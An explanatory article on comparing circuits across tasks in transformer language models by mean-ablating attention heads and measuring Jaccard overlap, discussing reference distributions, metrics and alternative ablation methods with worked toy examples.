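# Comparing circuits across tasks by mean-ablating attention heads and measuring Jaccard overlap

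## What is being compared when two tasks' circuits are compared?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts. One of its techniques, circuit comparison, measures how much two tasks depend on the same parts of a language model. In a common version, the parts are attention heads. For each task, the researcher replaces each head's output with its average, records how much worse the model does, and keeps the heads whose replacement hurts performance most. The Jaccard index of the two resulting sets is the number of heads they share divided by the number of heads that appear in at least one of them.

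Explaining how a model does even one small task takes a lot of work, and the explanation is more useful if parts of it also apply to other tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes the worst case, in which a model handles every task differently. Having a circuit for each task would then be no more useful to researchers than having the model itself.

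### What one head adds

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it produces a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, which keep one vector (a list of numbers) at each token position. Each vector starts as a code for its token and then passes through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP block (a small feed-forward network), both of which compute new vectors and add them to the existing ones. This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, but that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the vector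 at the last position into logits.

An MLP block works on one position at a time. Moving information between positions is the work of the attention heads, several of which run in parallel in each layer. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, the vector that one head adds at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j .$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ form the head's attention pattern, which sets how much the head takes from each position. The matrix $W_V$ determines what the head reads there, and $W_O$ determines how it writes the result into the stream. Both matrices are fixed after training, but the attention pattern and the contents of the stream change with every prompt, so the same head can carry different information on different tasks.

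The heads in a layer add their vectors together, so a researcher can replace one head's vector without changing what the others in that layer contribute. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model on which much of this work began, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads. The models that Li and Subramani (2026) studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have between 234 and 1,188 components, counting both heads and MLP blocks.

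### A task and its circuit

In this literature, a task is a set of prompts with known right answers and a metric that scores the model on them. The standard example is indirect object identification. For the prompt "Matthew and Robert had fun. Robert gave a ring to", the next word should be "Matthew", the name that appears only once.

The usual metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "Matthew" minus the logit of "Robert". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated prompts of this kind from 15 templates and found a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 examples. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. Exponentiating a logit difference gives a ratio of probabilities, so on a prompt with a difference of 3.56, the model gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one.

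The subtraction cancels anything that raises both names' scores equally, so ablating a head that only signals that some name should come next would barely change the metric, even though the model needs that signal to finish the sentence sensibly. The choice of metric therefore partly defines the task, and two studies of the same prompts can examine slightly different tasks if they use different metrics.

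A circuit is a subset of the model's components, with or without the connections between them, that a researcher holds responsible for the model's behaviour on a task. For indirect objects, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes, three of which carry the main story:

- Induction heads act at the second "Robert", attend to the token just after the first "Robert", and pass on where that first mention stood.
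- Inhibition heads act at the final "to", take up this signal, and write a vector that turns later heads' attention away from "Robert".
- Mover heads, also at "to", attend to the names in the prompt and copy the one they attend to most into the prediction, which with "Robert" suppressed is "Matthew".

Each of these descriptions needed its own experiment. To check that mover heads copy, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors for names through the heads' fixed weights. The same name came out among the top five predictions in over 95% of cases, against under 20% for an average head. When they disrupted the path from inhibition heads to mover heads, the mover heads attended more to the repeated name. For the induction heads, together with a related class that detects duplicates, they swapped in outputs from sentences where the position signal was different, and the logit difference fell by at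 least 88% as much as when they disrupted the inhibition heads themselves. Swapping in outputs from sentences with a different name at the same position produced less than 8% of that fall. So these heads mostly pass on a location and very little about which name stood there, which no one could have learned from a ranking of heads by importance.

A circuit's size also depends on what one counts. The 26 heads make up 18% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, but Wang and colleagues give the circuit's size as 1.1% because they count pairs of a head and a token position. A list of heads leaves out the connections between them. It also leaves out the positions, so it doesn't show that a head matters only at the second "Robert".

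A list of important heads leaves out most of what people usually mean by a mechanism. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) uses Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition, in which a mechanism performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. For a transformer, that means the computation the components carry out together, meaning which information they read, how they transform it and where they write it. The list supplies only the parts. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) criticises many interpretability studies for stopping there and treating finding the components that affect a behaviour as explaining it.

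### The procedure

Stripped down, a comparison between two tasks has four steps.

1. Score every head on each task. The researcher ablates one head at a time, usually by swapping its output for an average, and records the fall in the metric. GPT-2 small yields 144 scores per task.
2. Select a set for each task, by keeping either a fixed number of top heads or every head above some threshold.
3. Measure the overlap. If each set has ten heads and four appear in both, the two sets contain sixteen different heads between them and the Jaccard index is 4/16, or 0.25.
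4. Interpret the number, typically by reading a high value as a sign of shared machinery and a low one as a sign of separate machinery.

Published work varies at every step. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) follows the first step closely. It replaces each head's output in a small transformer with the mean over the batch and records the drop in accuracy, once for adding numbers written in reverse and once for subtracting them. It then averages the absolute differences between the two 6 × 6 grids of scores, without selecting a set of heads for each task. Li and Subramani do select sets and compute a Jaccard index, but their sets include MLP blocks as well as heads, and their main scores come from faster approximations rather than from ablating components one by one. A Jaccard index of 0.5 from their pipeline would therefore measure something different from a Jaccard index of 0.5 from mean-ablated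 heads.

The scoring step goes back to two papers from May 2019 on how many heads a model could do without. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set heads to zero one at a time in an English–French translation model. Only eight of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, the half of the model that processes the source sentence, changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount when removed, and removing four of those eight improved it. They repeated the ablations on a test set from a different domain and found a correlation above 0.5 between the two sets of effects, from which they concluded that the most important heads are "universally" important. This was an early but fairly undemanding test of overlap, since the task in both cases was English-to-French translation. A parallel check on a language-inference model also changed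 the domain but not the task.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) ranked encoder heads by a relevance score and looked for recognisable roles among the top ones, such as attending to the neighbouring word, to a grammatically related word, or to the rarest word in the sentence. They then trained the model to switch heads off. The English–Russian model could lose 38 of its 48 encoder heads with a drop of 0.15 in BLEU, a standard translation score, and the heads with recognisable positional or grammatical roles were switched off last.

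The indirect-object circuit of 2022 introduced the idea of a set of heads with an account of how they work together. Wang and colleagues found it by tracing effects backwards from the logits, swapping in activations from altered prompts along particular paths, rather than by ranking heads by the effect of ablating them. To test the circuit, they used mean ablation to switch off everything outside it. Comparisons between tasks followed in 2023, when Merullo and colleagues examined this circuit alongside the one for naming an object's colour.

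### Three claims that often run together

When the overlap is high, people say the two tasks "share a circuit", which can mean at least three things.

Saying that two tasks share a circuit can mean that ablating the same heads hurts both tasks. This is the claim that a Jaccard index gives direct evidence about, but it is weaker than it sounds. Li and Subramani point out that a component may be critical for one task only because it is critical for every task, in which case we learn little about either task from finding it in both sets. For example, a head that helps keep the model's output grammatical could be in the important sets for both arithmetic and geography.

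A stronger reading is that the same heads do the same job on both tasks, meaning that each head reads the same kind of information, transforms it the same way and affects the same later components. The induction heads above show how this can fail while the first claim holds. Researchers first described these heads as continuing repeated sequences. When A has appeared followed by B, and A appears again, the head copies B into the prediction. On "Matthew and Robert had fun. Robert gave a ring to", that job would mean promoting "had" after the second "Robert". In the indirect-object circuit, the heads' output instead points to the first "Robert". A study that ranked heads on both tasks could well find the same induction heads near the top of both lists. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) makes the more general point that different tasks can reuse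 a head, and the head may still produce distinct outputs for each.

*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence. Its prompts state which arrows exist between three points, and an instruction tells the model which of these facts to read. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, Mohapatra and Bassett edited the activations in an early layer so that the model read a different fact from the same written prompt. The same later heads then responded to the new fact, and their influence on components further along also changed. Whether the heads kept the same job depends on how finely the job is described. I think one could reasonably describe it as "pass on the relevant fact", in which case the heads kept their job and only received a different fact to pass on.

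The third reading is that the model runs the same algorithm on both tasks, meaning the same sequence of steps, whichever heads carry them out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) splits a mechanistic explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", its location in the network. Two tasks can share an algorithm but not a location, because a model may have several heads that can perform the same step and use different ones on different tasks. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports a similar pattern across six instruction-following tasks. The broad division of labour stayed stable, with heads mostly gathering and routing information and neurons mostly storing it and acting on it, but the top-ranked heads and neurons overlapped only to a limited extent. This result does not test the head-only procedure, because the rankings include individual neurons, and a shared division of labour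 is a much looser similarity than a shared algorithm.

The third claim, that two tasks run the same algorithm, is difficult to assess because it depends on how loosely the steps are described. "Find the right word earlier in the prompt and copy it" fits both the indirect-object task and the continuation of a repeated sequence. In more detail, the model removes a repeated name and outputs the remaining one in the first task, while in the second it looks up what followed an earlier match. A coarse enough description will make almost any two tasks run the same algorithm, so the claim is only meaningful once someone has written down the steps and specified an experiment that could show them to be wrong.

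The same heads can matter for two tasks while doing different jobs in each. Even if the heads do the same jobs in both tasks, they can feed into one another in a different order and so carry out a different algorithm. Two tasks can also run the same algorithm through entirely different heads.

*Extrapolation by Association* illustrates the usual gap in inferring shared circuits from similar ablation maps. It starts from the premise that if two tasks reuse the same attention circuitry, their ablation maps should be similar. That seems right, at least when the heads that matter do so to a similar degree on both tasks. The maps for addition and subtraction do look similar, and the paper takes this to suggest that their circuits overlap. But this inference reverses the premise. Similar maps are good evidence of shared circuitry only to the extent that tasks with different circuitry would have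 produced different maps.

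## What does mean ablation of one head measure?

An ablation map has one number per head, and each number comes from a subtraction. The researcher takes the model's average performance on a task and subtracts its average performance when one head writes a fixed output whatever the prompt. Let $m(s)$ be the task metric on prompt $s$, and let $m_h(s)$ be the metric on the same prompt with head $h$'s output fixed at its mean. Over $N$ prompts, the head importance score is

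$$I_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl[m(s_n) - m_h(s_n)\bigr].$$

If ablating a head lowered GPT-2 small's mean logit difference on the indirect-object prompts from 3.56 to 2.06, that head would score 1.5. A score of zero means the ablation did not change the mean logit difference, and a negative score means the model did better without the head's usual output.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give a version of this formula that covers any component. They require the ablated model to differ from the original only in that component's value, since the aim is to interpret the original. The weights therefore stay fixed, with no retraining to compensate for the ablation.

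### Computing the scores

1. Run the model once on every prompt. Record the metric, and average each head's output over the prompts.
2. Pick a head and run the model on every prompt again, overwriting that head's output with the stored mean. Let everything after it compute as usual.
3. Subtract the new average metric from the original one, restore the head, and move on to the next.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) gives the number of ablation runs as the number of layers times the heads per layer, which is 144 for GPT-2 small. With 200 prompts, the second step takes 144 × 200 = 28,800 prompt evaluations, on top of the 200 in the first step. This takes little compute for a small model. Li and Subramani used approximations because their largest model has 1,188 components and they used 1,000 prompts per task, so the same procedure would take nearly 1.2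 million evaluations for each of six tasks.

Implementations differ in where they insert the mean. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) inserts it just before the head's output matrix $W_O$, while other work replaces the vector after $W_O$. Both give the same score because $W_O$ is linear, so multiplying the average by $W_O$ gives the same vector as averaging the products.

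### Averaging position by position

A head writes a separate vector at each token position, so its "average output" is usually a list of averages, one for each position. If $h_i(s)$ is the vector that the head writes at position $i$ on prompt $s$, the replacement at that position is

$$\bar h_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} h_i(s_n).$$

This works well if each position has the same role in every prompt. Suppose the prompts include both "Matthew and Robert had fun. Robert gave a ring to" and "When Matthew and Robert went to the store, Robert gave a ring to". Counting each word and punctuation mark as one token, position 11 is the final "to" in the shorter prompt and "gave" in the longer one. A mover head writes a name at the final "to" and probably something different at "gave". The average blends the two, so inserting it into the shorter prompt removes the particular name and also weakens the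 signal that a name should come next. Part of the score then reflects a difference between sentence templates.

Positions near the end of long prompts have the opposite problem, because few prompts reach them. If only one prompt reaches position 14, the average there is that prompt's own output, so ablating the head at that position changes nothing, even though the model makes its prediction there.

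Wang and colleagues dealt with this by averaging only over prompts from the same template, so that each position kept its grammatical role. Researchers can also align prompts from the end, or use a single average for all positions. With a single average, though, ablation also removes any differences in the head's output between positions. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* uses different averages for different metrics. For tasks that give the model a few solved examples, it uses the head's average output at the last token as the replacement. To measure prediction error on 10,000 web documents, it inserts averages from natural text at every position.

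Free-form problems are harder to align. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) studied models that write long solutions to mathematics problems, using prompts that varied in length, content and stage of reasoning. In a pilot on a competition benchmark, they mean-ablated five heads that had become active with reasoning training and, separately, five heads from the model's earlier circuit. The score fell from about 60 to about 50 in both cases, and they switched to zero ablation. The two groups may have mattered equally, but a badly aligned average can also do similar damage whichever heads it replaces, and the pilot result is consistent with both explanations.

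### What the ablation removes

Park and colleagues also split a head's output into two parts, which makes it easier to see what each kind of ablation does:

$$h_i(s) = \bar h_i + d_i(s).$$

The mean $\bar h_i$ is the same for every prompt, and the deviation $d_i(s)$ is the difference between the head's output on prompt $s$ and that mean. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zero ablation removes both. If a head copies names, mean ablation removes the information about which name it is but can leave the information that it is a name.

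A toy model shows how much the two methods' results can differ. The right answer is A on half the prompts and B on the other half, and $x$ is +1 when it is A and −1 when it is B. Head 1 writes $2x$, and head 2 writes 1.5 on every prompt. A later layer multiplies the two numbers, and the product, $3x$, is the logit of A minus the logit of B. The right answer's logit is therefore always 3 higher than the wrong answer's.

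| Ablation | Head 1 writes | Head 2 writes | Logit difference | Importance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2x$ | 1.5 | 3 | – |
| Mean, head 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean, head 2 | $2x$ | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Zero, head 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Zero, head 2 | $2x$ | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Head 1's average output is 0, since its 2s and −2s cancel, so mean ablation and zero ablation both give it a score of 3. Head 2 always writes 1.5, so mean ablation changes nothing, but the model fails completely when zero ablation removes that 1.5. The scores also aren't shares of a total. Zero ablation gives each head a score of 3, even though the whole logit difference is only 3, because removing either one makes the product zero.

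Whether head 2 belongs to the circuit depends on what we are asking. It carries no information about the prompt, and we could build the 1.5 into the later layer and delete the head. Suppose the same model has a second task in which head 2 writes 1.5 on half the prompts and −1.5 on the other half, independently of head 1, and the sign of the product again decides the answer. Each head now has a mean-ablation score of 3. If we keep every head with a positive score, the sets are {1} for the first task and {1, 2} for the second, a Jaccard index of 0.5. The later layer multiplies the same two heads' outputs in both tasks, so the sets differ only because head 2's output is constant across the first task's prompts.

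The usual argument against zero ablation is that a head may write a large constant, which zeroing would remove. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) makes this argument before mean-ablating the heads in the first layer of a model that continues number sequences. The mean squared error rose from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The paper concludes that these heads' outputs do not depend much on their inputs, but the result shows only that variation in the outputs had little effect on the error. The outputs could still vary a lot in ways that no later component uses.

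In other cases the deviation seems to account for most of the damage. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares zero and mean ablation on the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that it ranked most important for GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The drop was 40.6 with zeros and 36.3 with means, with standard deviations around 6. Keeping the heads' average outputs barely helped, so these heads matter mainly because of how their outputs vary between problems.

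Some of the drop can also come from the inserted value. In the toy model, head 1 only writes 2 or −2, so the later layer never normally receives a 0 from it. Multiplying by 0 does no harm there beyond losing the answer, but a real layer might respond to an unfamiliar input in many ways. Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm from the inserted value "spoofing". To estimate how much each contributes, they searched for the replacement constant that did the least damage. For the median head or MLP block on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, that constant caused 33.0% as much loss as the mean. Neither constant contains any information about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute the other two-thirds to spoofing. The median component probably matters little to this task, and the proportion could well be different for the heads at the top of a ranking. Still, a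 mean-ablation score clearly measures more than lost information, and its size depends on which prompts supply the average.

### Effects through later layers

Ablating the head changes the residual stream from which every later layer computes its output. The importance score therefore measures the total effect of the ablation, including the changes it causes in later layers.

*Successor Heads* (2023) describes how to separate a head's direct and indirect effects. The direct effect is what the head adds to the logits by itself. To measure it, we run the model normally and replace the head's output with its mean only at the very end, after all other components have run. The indirect effect is what the head changes through other components. To measure that, we replace the output at the head itself and restore the original output at the end. The two effects add up to the total, apart from a rescaling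 step before the logits. In the toy model, head 1's score of 3 is entirely indirect, because only the multiplying layer writes to the logits.

The inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit also work mostly through other heads, by changing where the mover heads attend. Freezing attention can test for this kind of influence. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) records every head's attention weights in one run, then reuses those weights in a second run while ablating a head. Later heads still receive different content, but from the same positions as before. Inhibition heads should lose most of their score under this procedure. For the heads in that paper, ordinary and attention-preserving ablation gave similar results, though both used zeros rather than means.

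A head's total effect does not show whether the head affects the answer directly or through later components. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares two arrangements of components that look identical when a researcher replaces one component's output at a time. In one, component A affects the model's answer only through component B. In the other, A affects the answer directly, and B reads A's output and boosts or partly cancels it. A head could be in the first arrangement on one task and the second on another, and still get the same score on both. Later components can also make up for part of what the ablated head did, which lowers its score.

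### Negative scores

A negative score means the metric rose when the head's output was replaced with its average. Some heads do make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues found two in GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head), by altering only the direct path from each head to the logits. Both attend to names as mover heads do, but lower the logits of those names. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, which would reduce the training penalty for being confidently wrong.

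A head can also score below zero without opposing the right answer. On a prompt the model gets wrong, the logit difference is negative, and damage that makes the model less confident overall moves the difference up towards zero. A generally useful head could then look harmful on a task the model does badly. A small negative score may also just be noise from the sample of prompts.

Averaging can hide effects of opposite sign. If a head adds 2 to the logit difference on half the prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half, its average contribution is 0.5, which looks like a modest positive effect. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) reports something similar in a classifier. The classifier lost 257 of its correct positive answers when the six heads that contributed most to them were ablated, but it classified 50 more negative cases correctly. When the effects differ this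 much between kinds of prompt, the overall score depends partly on how many of each kind the task contains.

### How the metric changes the ranking

Suppose a task has three prompts, on which the right answer leads the wrong one by 6, 3 and 0.5 logits, and suppose that these two answers are the only possible ones. Each of three heads matters for one prompt. Ablating head P cuts the lead of 6 to 2, ablating head Q cuts the lead of 3 to 0.1, and ablating head R turns the lead of 0.5 into a deficit of 0.5. Averaged over the three prompts, the scores are:

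| Head | Fall in logit difference | Fall in probability of the right answer | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | **1.33** | 3.9 points | 0 |
| Q | 0.97 | **14.3 points** | 0 |
| R | 0.33 | 8.2 points | **33.3 points** |

Each metric ranks a different head first. Ablating head P changes the logit difference most, by 4 logits, but the model was so confident on that prompt that the probability hardly moves. Ablating head Q changes the logit difference less, but it changes the probability most because it brings the model close to even odds, where probability is most sensitive. Accuracy changes only when head R is ablated, because only that ablation changes an answer.

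Accuracy is especially unsuited to ranking single heads because ablating one head often changes no answers. With 200 prompts, accuracy can change only in steps of half a percentage point, and many heads may tie with a change of zero. Heimersheim and Nanda consider such metrics better suited to checking whether the model can still do the task when a whole circuit is tested. They trust the logit difference most for finding components. A head's output changes the logit difference by roughly a fixed amount, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

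Measuring probability can also miss heads that hurt performance. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, used activation patching rather than mean ablation. They changed the repeated name in each prompt, then restored the original output of one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for a harmful head meant −0.027 or lower. The model gave the original right name a probability of only 0.03 on the changed prompts, so no head could lower it by more than that. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022 and went undetected. It was detected when they used the logit difference, which has no such floor. Mean ablation starts from unaltered prompts, so the limit is a ceiling instead. If the model already gives the right answer a probability of 98%, removing a harmful head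 can add at most 2 percentage points. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) describes a related problem in multiple-choice questions, where the effects of components that push down particular answers show up in the logits but can disappear once the model converts the logits into probabilities.

The logit difference can fall because the right answer's logit drops or because the wrong answer's logit rises, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two separately. Another metric, KL divergence, measures how far the model's whole output distribution moves from the original. Any change counts as an effect, so heads score high whether they help the model do the task, hinder it, or affect something unrelated.

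Running the model takes most of the compute, so there is little reason to calculate only one metric. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) stores the right answer's logit and probability, the KL divergence and the accuracy from each of its zero-ablation runs, so the metrics can be compared later without repeating the ablations. An overlap that appears under several metrics is more convincing than one that appears under accuracy alone.

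### What a high score shows

A high score shows that the head's variation across these prompts affects this metric. It doesn't show what the variation represents, which could be a name, a position, or some feature of the sentence that happened to differ between prompts. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) addresses this by making a prediction before ablating. It ranks heads in an image model by how much demographic information they seem to carry, then mean-ablates the top ones and checks whether the model's classifications shift in the direction the ranking implies.

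It also compares the result with ten random draws of heads from the same layers, because removing almost any heads can do some damage. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, knocking out five random heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered the GSM8K score by 6.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8. A drop of 36 or 41 is clearly larger than that, while a drop of 8 would be hard to distinguish from the effect of removing random heads.

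## Which average should replace the head's output?

Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of prompts, called the reference distribution, so it removes only what varies across those prompts. The choice of prompts mostly determines how broadly a task is defined, but when a researcher compares two tasks, it can also determine whether ablation detects a head whose output distinguishes them.

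### Four candidate averages

Several signals help the model complete "Matthew and Robert had fun. Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew", including the names themselves, the repetition of one name, and the fact that a name should come next. Which of these signals the head's average output preserves depends on the prompts used to compute it.

| Prompts behind the average | What the average keeps | What ablation removes |
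|---|---|---|
| The task's own prompts | That a name is repeated, and that a name comes next | Which names appear, and which one is repeated |
| The same templates with no repeated name | That a name comes next | Which names appear, and that one is repeated |
| General text | Whatever the head writes on text of all kinds | Nearly everything specific to the task |
| Prompts from both tasks being compared | Whatever the two tasks have in common | What varies within each task, and what distinguishes them |

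The simplest choice is to average the head's output over the task's own prompts, as in Li and Janson's definition of mean ablation. But every indirect-object prompt repeats a name, so a head that only signals "this name has appeared before" writes much the same vector at the repeated name in each prompt. Replacing its output with the average then changes little, and the head would score close to zero even if the model could not do the task without it.

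Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by computing their averages on prompts with random, distinct names, such as "Matthew and Robert had fun. Susan gave a ring to". No name appears twice in these prompts, so inserting the average into an ordinary prompt removes the repetition signal. A name still comes next in each prompt, so the average keeps that information.

Researchers call prompts like these corrupted, but they use the word for very different changes. For indirect objects, Li and Subramani swap the roles of the two names, so a name still appears twice and the average keeps the repetition signal. For addition, they pair each problem with another from the same batch, so an average over the corrupted prompts is nearly the same as an average over the task's own prompts. In a task where the model completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", Li and Janson follow earlier work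 in changing the first year to one ending in 01, which makes every later year a valid answer. The average then keeps the signal that two digits should follow but loses the information about which year they must exceed.

Averaging over general text removes the most task-specific signal. Few web pages call for a name at any given position, so the average contains little of that signal, and heads that supply it can score well. The drawback is that the inserted vector matches the prompt less closely. Position 11 of a web page has nothing in common with the final "to" of an indirect-object sentence, so the vector may disrupt later layers, which never receive it in that setting.

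The number of prompts used to compute the average also matters. In the two-head model from the previous section, head 1 writes 2 or −2 depending on which answer is right, so its average should be 0. With only four reference prompts, the chance of an even split between the answers is 6/16, or 37.5%. If three of the four have the same answer, the average is 1 or −1, and ablation replaces the head's information about the current prompt with a bias toward that answer on every prompt.

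### Comparing two tasks

The same model shows how the choice of average affects a comparison between tasks. A later layer multiplies the two heads' outputs to produce the logit difference. On task A, head 2 always writes 1.5, so the right answer leads by 2 × 1.5 = 3. On task B, head 2 always writes 0.5, so the lead is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Head 2's output depends on the task, and this makes the model more confident on task A.

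If the pool has equal numbers of prompts from each task, head 2's pooled mean is 1.0. Replacing the head's output with this mean gives a lead of 2 on both tasks.

| Replacement for head 2 | Lead on task A | Score on task A | Lead on task B | Score on task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | – | 1 | – |
| Each task's own mean | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pooled mean | 2 | +1 | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | +3 | 0 | +1 |

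With own-task means, head 2 scores 0 on both tasks and seems irrelevant to either. The pooled mean reveals the difference between the tasks. Head 2's negative score on task B means only that an output of 1.0 would give a larger lead than its normal 0.5. The head still matters for task B, because setting its output to zero destroys performance there.

Head 1 averages 0 on each task and in the pool, so it scores 3 on task A and 1 on task B under all three methods. If a researcher keeps every head with a positive score, own-task means give {1} for both tasks, a Jaccard index of 1. Pooled means give {1, 2} for task A and {1} for task B, an index of 0.5. Zero ablation gives {1, 2} for both tasks, an index of 1. Ranking the pooled scores by absolute size would also put both heads in both sets, even though head 2's behaviour is what separates the tasks.

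Pooled scores depend on the mixture, too. If a share $p$ of the pool comes from task A, head 2's pooled mean is $0.5 + p$, and its scores are

$$I_A = 2 - 2p, \qquad I_B = -2p .$$

The gap between them is always 2, but the individual scores depend on $p$. With three task A prompts for each task B prompt, the scores are +0.5 and −1.5, and head 2 might no longer clear the threshold for task A. Adding another task has a similar effect. Suppose head 2 writes 2.5 on a task C, and the pool has equal numbers of prompts from all three tasks. The pooled mean is now 1.5, which is what head 2 writes on task A, so its score there falls to 0 even though the model does task A the same way as before.

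Own-task means are therefore better for finding heads that help the model get from a particular prompt to its answer, while pooled means are better for finding heads that help it recognise the task. Own-task scores also don't depend on which other tasks are in the study. Computing both takes twice as many ablation runs, but a head that scores near zero with own-task means and well away from zero with pooled means is a good candidate for carrying a task signal.

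Pooling is harder with real tasks than this example suggests. If one task calls for a name and the other for a number, a head's average output across both may not resemble its output on either, and part of the head's score may reflect how unusual that average is.

The issue already arises when Li and Subramani test one task's circuit on another task. Their mean-ablation runs insert averages from the second task. For instance, when they ablate the addition circuit on multiple-choice questions, they insert averages over corrupted multiple-choice prompts. Any signal that stays constant across those prompts therefore survives, including a signal that the prompt is a multiple-choice question.

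### Zero, resample and optimal ablation

Zero ablation needs no reference distribution, so the replacement is the same on every task, and adding a task to the study can't change the other tasks' scores. Park and colleagues defend the method as a way to test what happens when a group of heads is switched off completely. They treat a large drop as evidence only that the model needs those heads in that sense.

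The objection to using zero is that, as Li and Subramani note, there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral value for the model. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* gives the usual case for the mean, which is that it is less likely to produce activations that never occur in normal operation. The mean can still produce them, as it does for head 1, which never outputs its own average.

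Training with dropout, which switches off random components, could make zero a neutral value, because the model learns to treat a zero as missing information. But Li and Janson point out that dropout also encourages the model to spread each computation over several components, which makes the computation harder to locate. Training with dropout would also produce a different model from the one the researcher set out to explain.

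Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another randomly chosen prompt. Its advantage is that the head actually produces such values, but the inserted value can encode specific, incorrect information. On task A, resampling head 1 gives the correct sign half the time and the opposite sign half the time, so the logit difference is 3 or −3. The average is 0, as with mean ablation, and head 1's score is 3 under both methods.

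A different metric, cross-entropy loss, distinguishes the two methods. It is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so it is high when the model is confidently wrong. Mean ablation leaves the model undecided and raises the loss by about 0.64. Resampling leaves the loss unchanged on half the prompts and raises it by 3 on the other half, an average rise of 1.5. Both methods remove the same information, but resampling raises the average loss more than twice as much because it sometimes makes the model confidently wrong.

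Li and Janson introduced optimal ablation, which replaces the head's output with the constant that least disturbs the model's original predictions. They start from the task mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent until the loss stops falling. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant. This includes random replacements, because their expected damage is an average over the constants they might insert, and the best constant does no more damage than that average.

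This makes optimal ablation the most direct measure of what the model loses without a head's information about the prompt. But it requires a separate search for every head, and it can't always remove the effect of the inserted value. If a head normally sends a strong and exact signal, later layers may not treat any constant as missing information. A well-chosen constant might also activate a mechanism that the model didn't use before, although Li and Janson think this is unlikely for sufficiently complex tasks.

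The researcher must still choose a reference distribution, meaning the prompts to fit the constant on. Fitting on task A alone gives a best constant of 1.5 for head 2, and the head scores zero, as it did with its own-task mean.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, scoring attention heads and MLP blocks together. They used counterfactual ablation as the reference method, which replaces each component's output with its output on a paired prompt with different names. They consider it probably the best of the earlier methods where suitable pairs exist, because the two prompts share most of their tokens. However, the replacement depends on the original prompt and can leak information about it, so counterfactual ablation is not a ground truth.

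| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Damage from the optimal constant as a share of this method's damage, median component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean over the task's prompts | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Mean over prompts with changed names | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |

Zero ablation gives a noticeably different ranking. The two kinds of mean agree about equally well with the benchmark ranking, but their own rankings could still differ from each other, so the reference distribution may still matter here. These correlations also cover every component, including the many that probably have little effect on the task, so they are weak evidence of whether the same heads rank highest.

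### What the choice did to published circuits

The effects can grow when a researcher ablates many components at once, as in faithfulness tests, which measure how much of the full model's performance remains after ablating everything outside a circuit. Wang and colleagues used means over the prompts with changed names and reported that their indirect-object circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

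Re-tests in 2024 gave different figures for the same circuit. Ablating the connections outside the circuit, rather than the heads, raised average faithfulness to nearly 150%, meaning the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the intact model did. Faithfulness also rose as more prompts went into the mean, and a mean over about four prompts reproduced the original 87%. This is probably because small samples leave traces of particular names in the mean, which push the model towards particular wrong answers.

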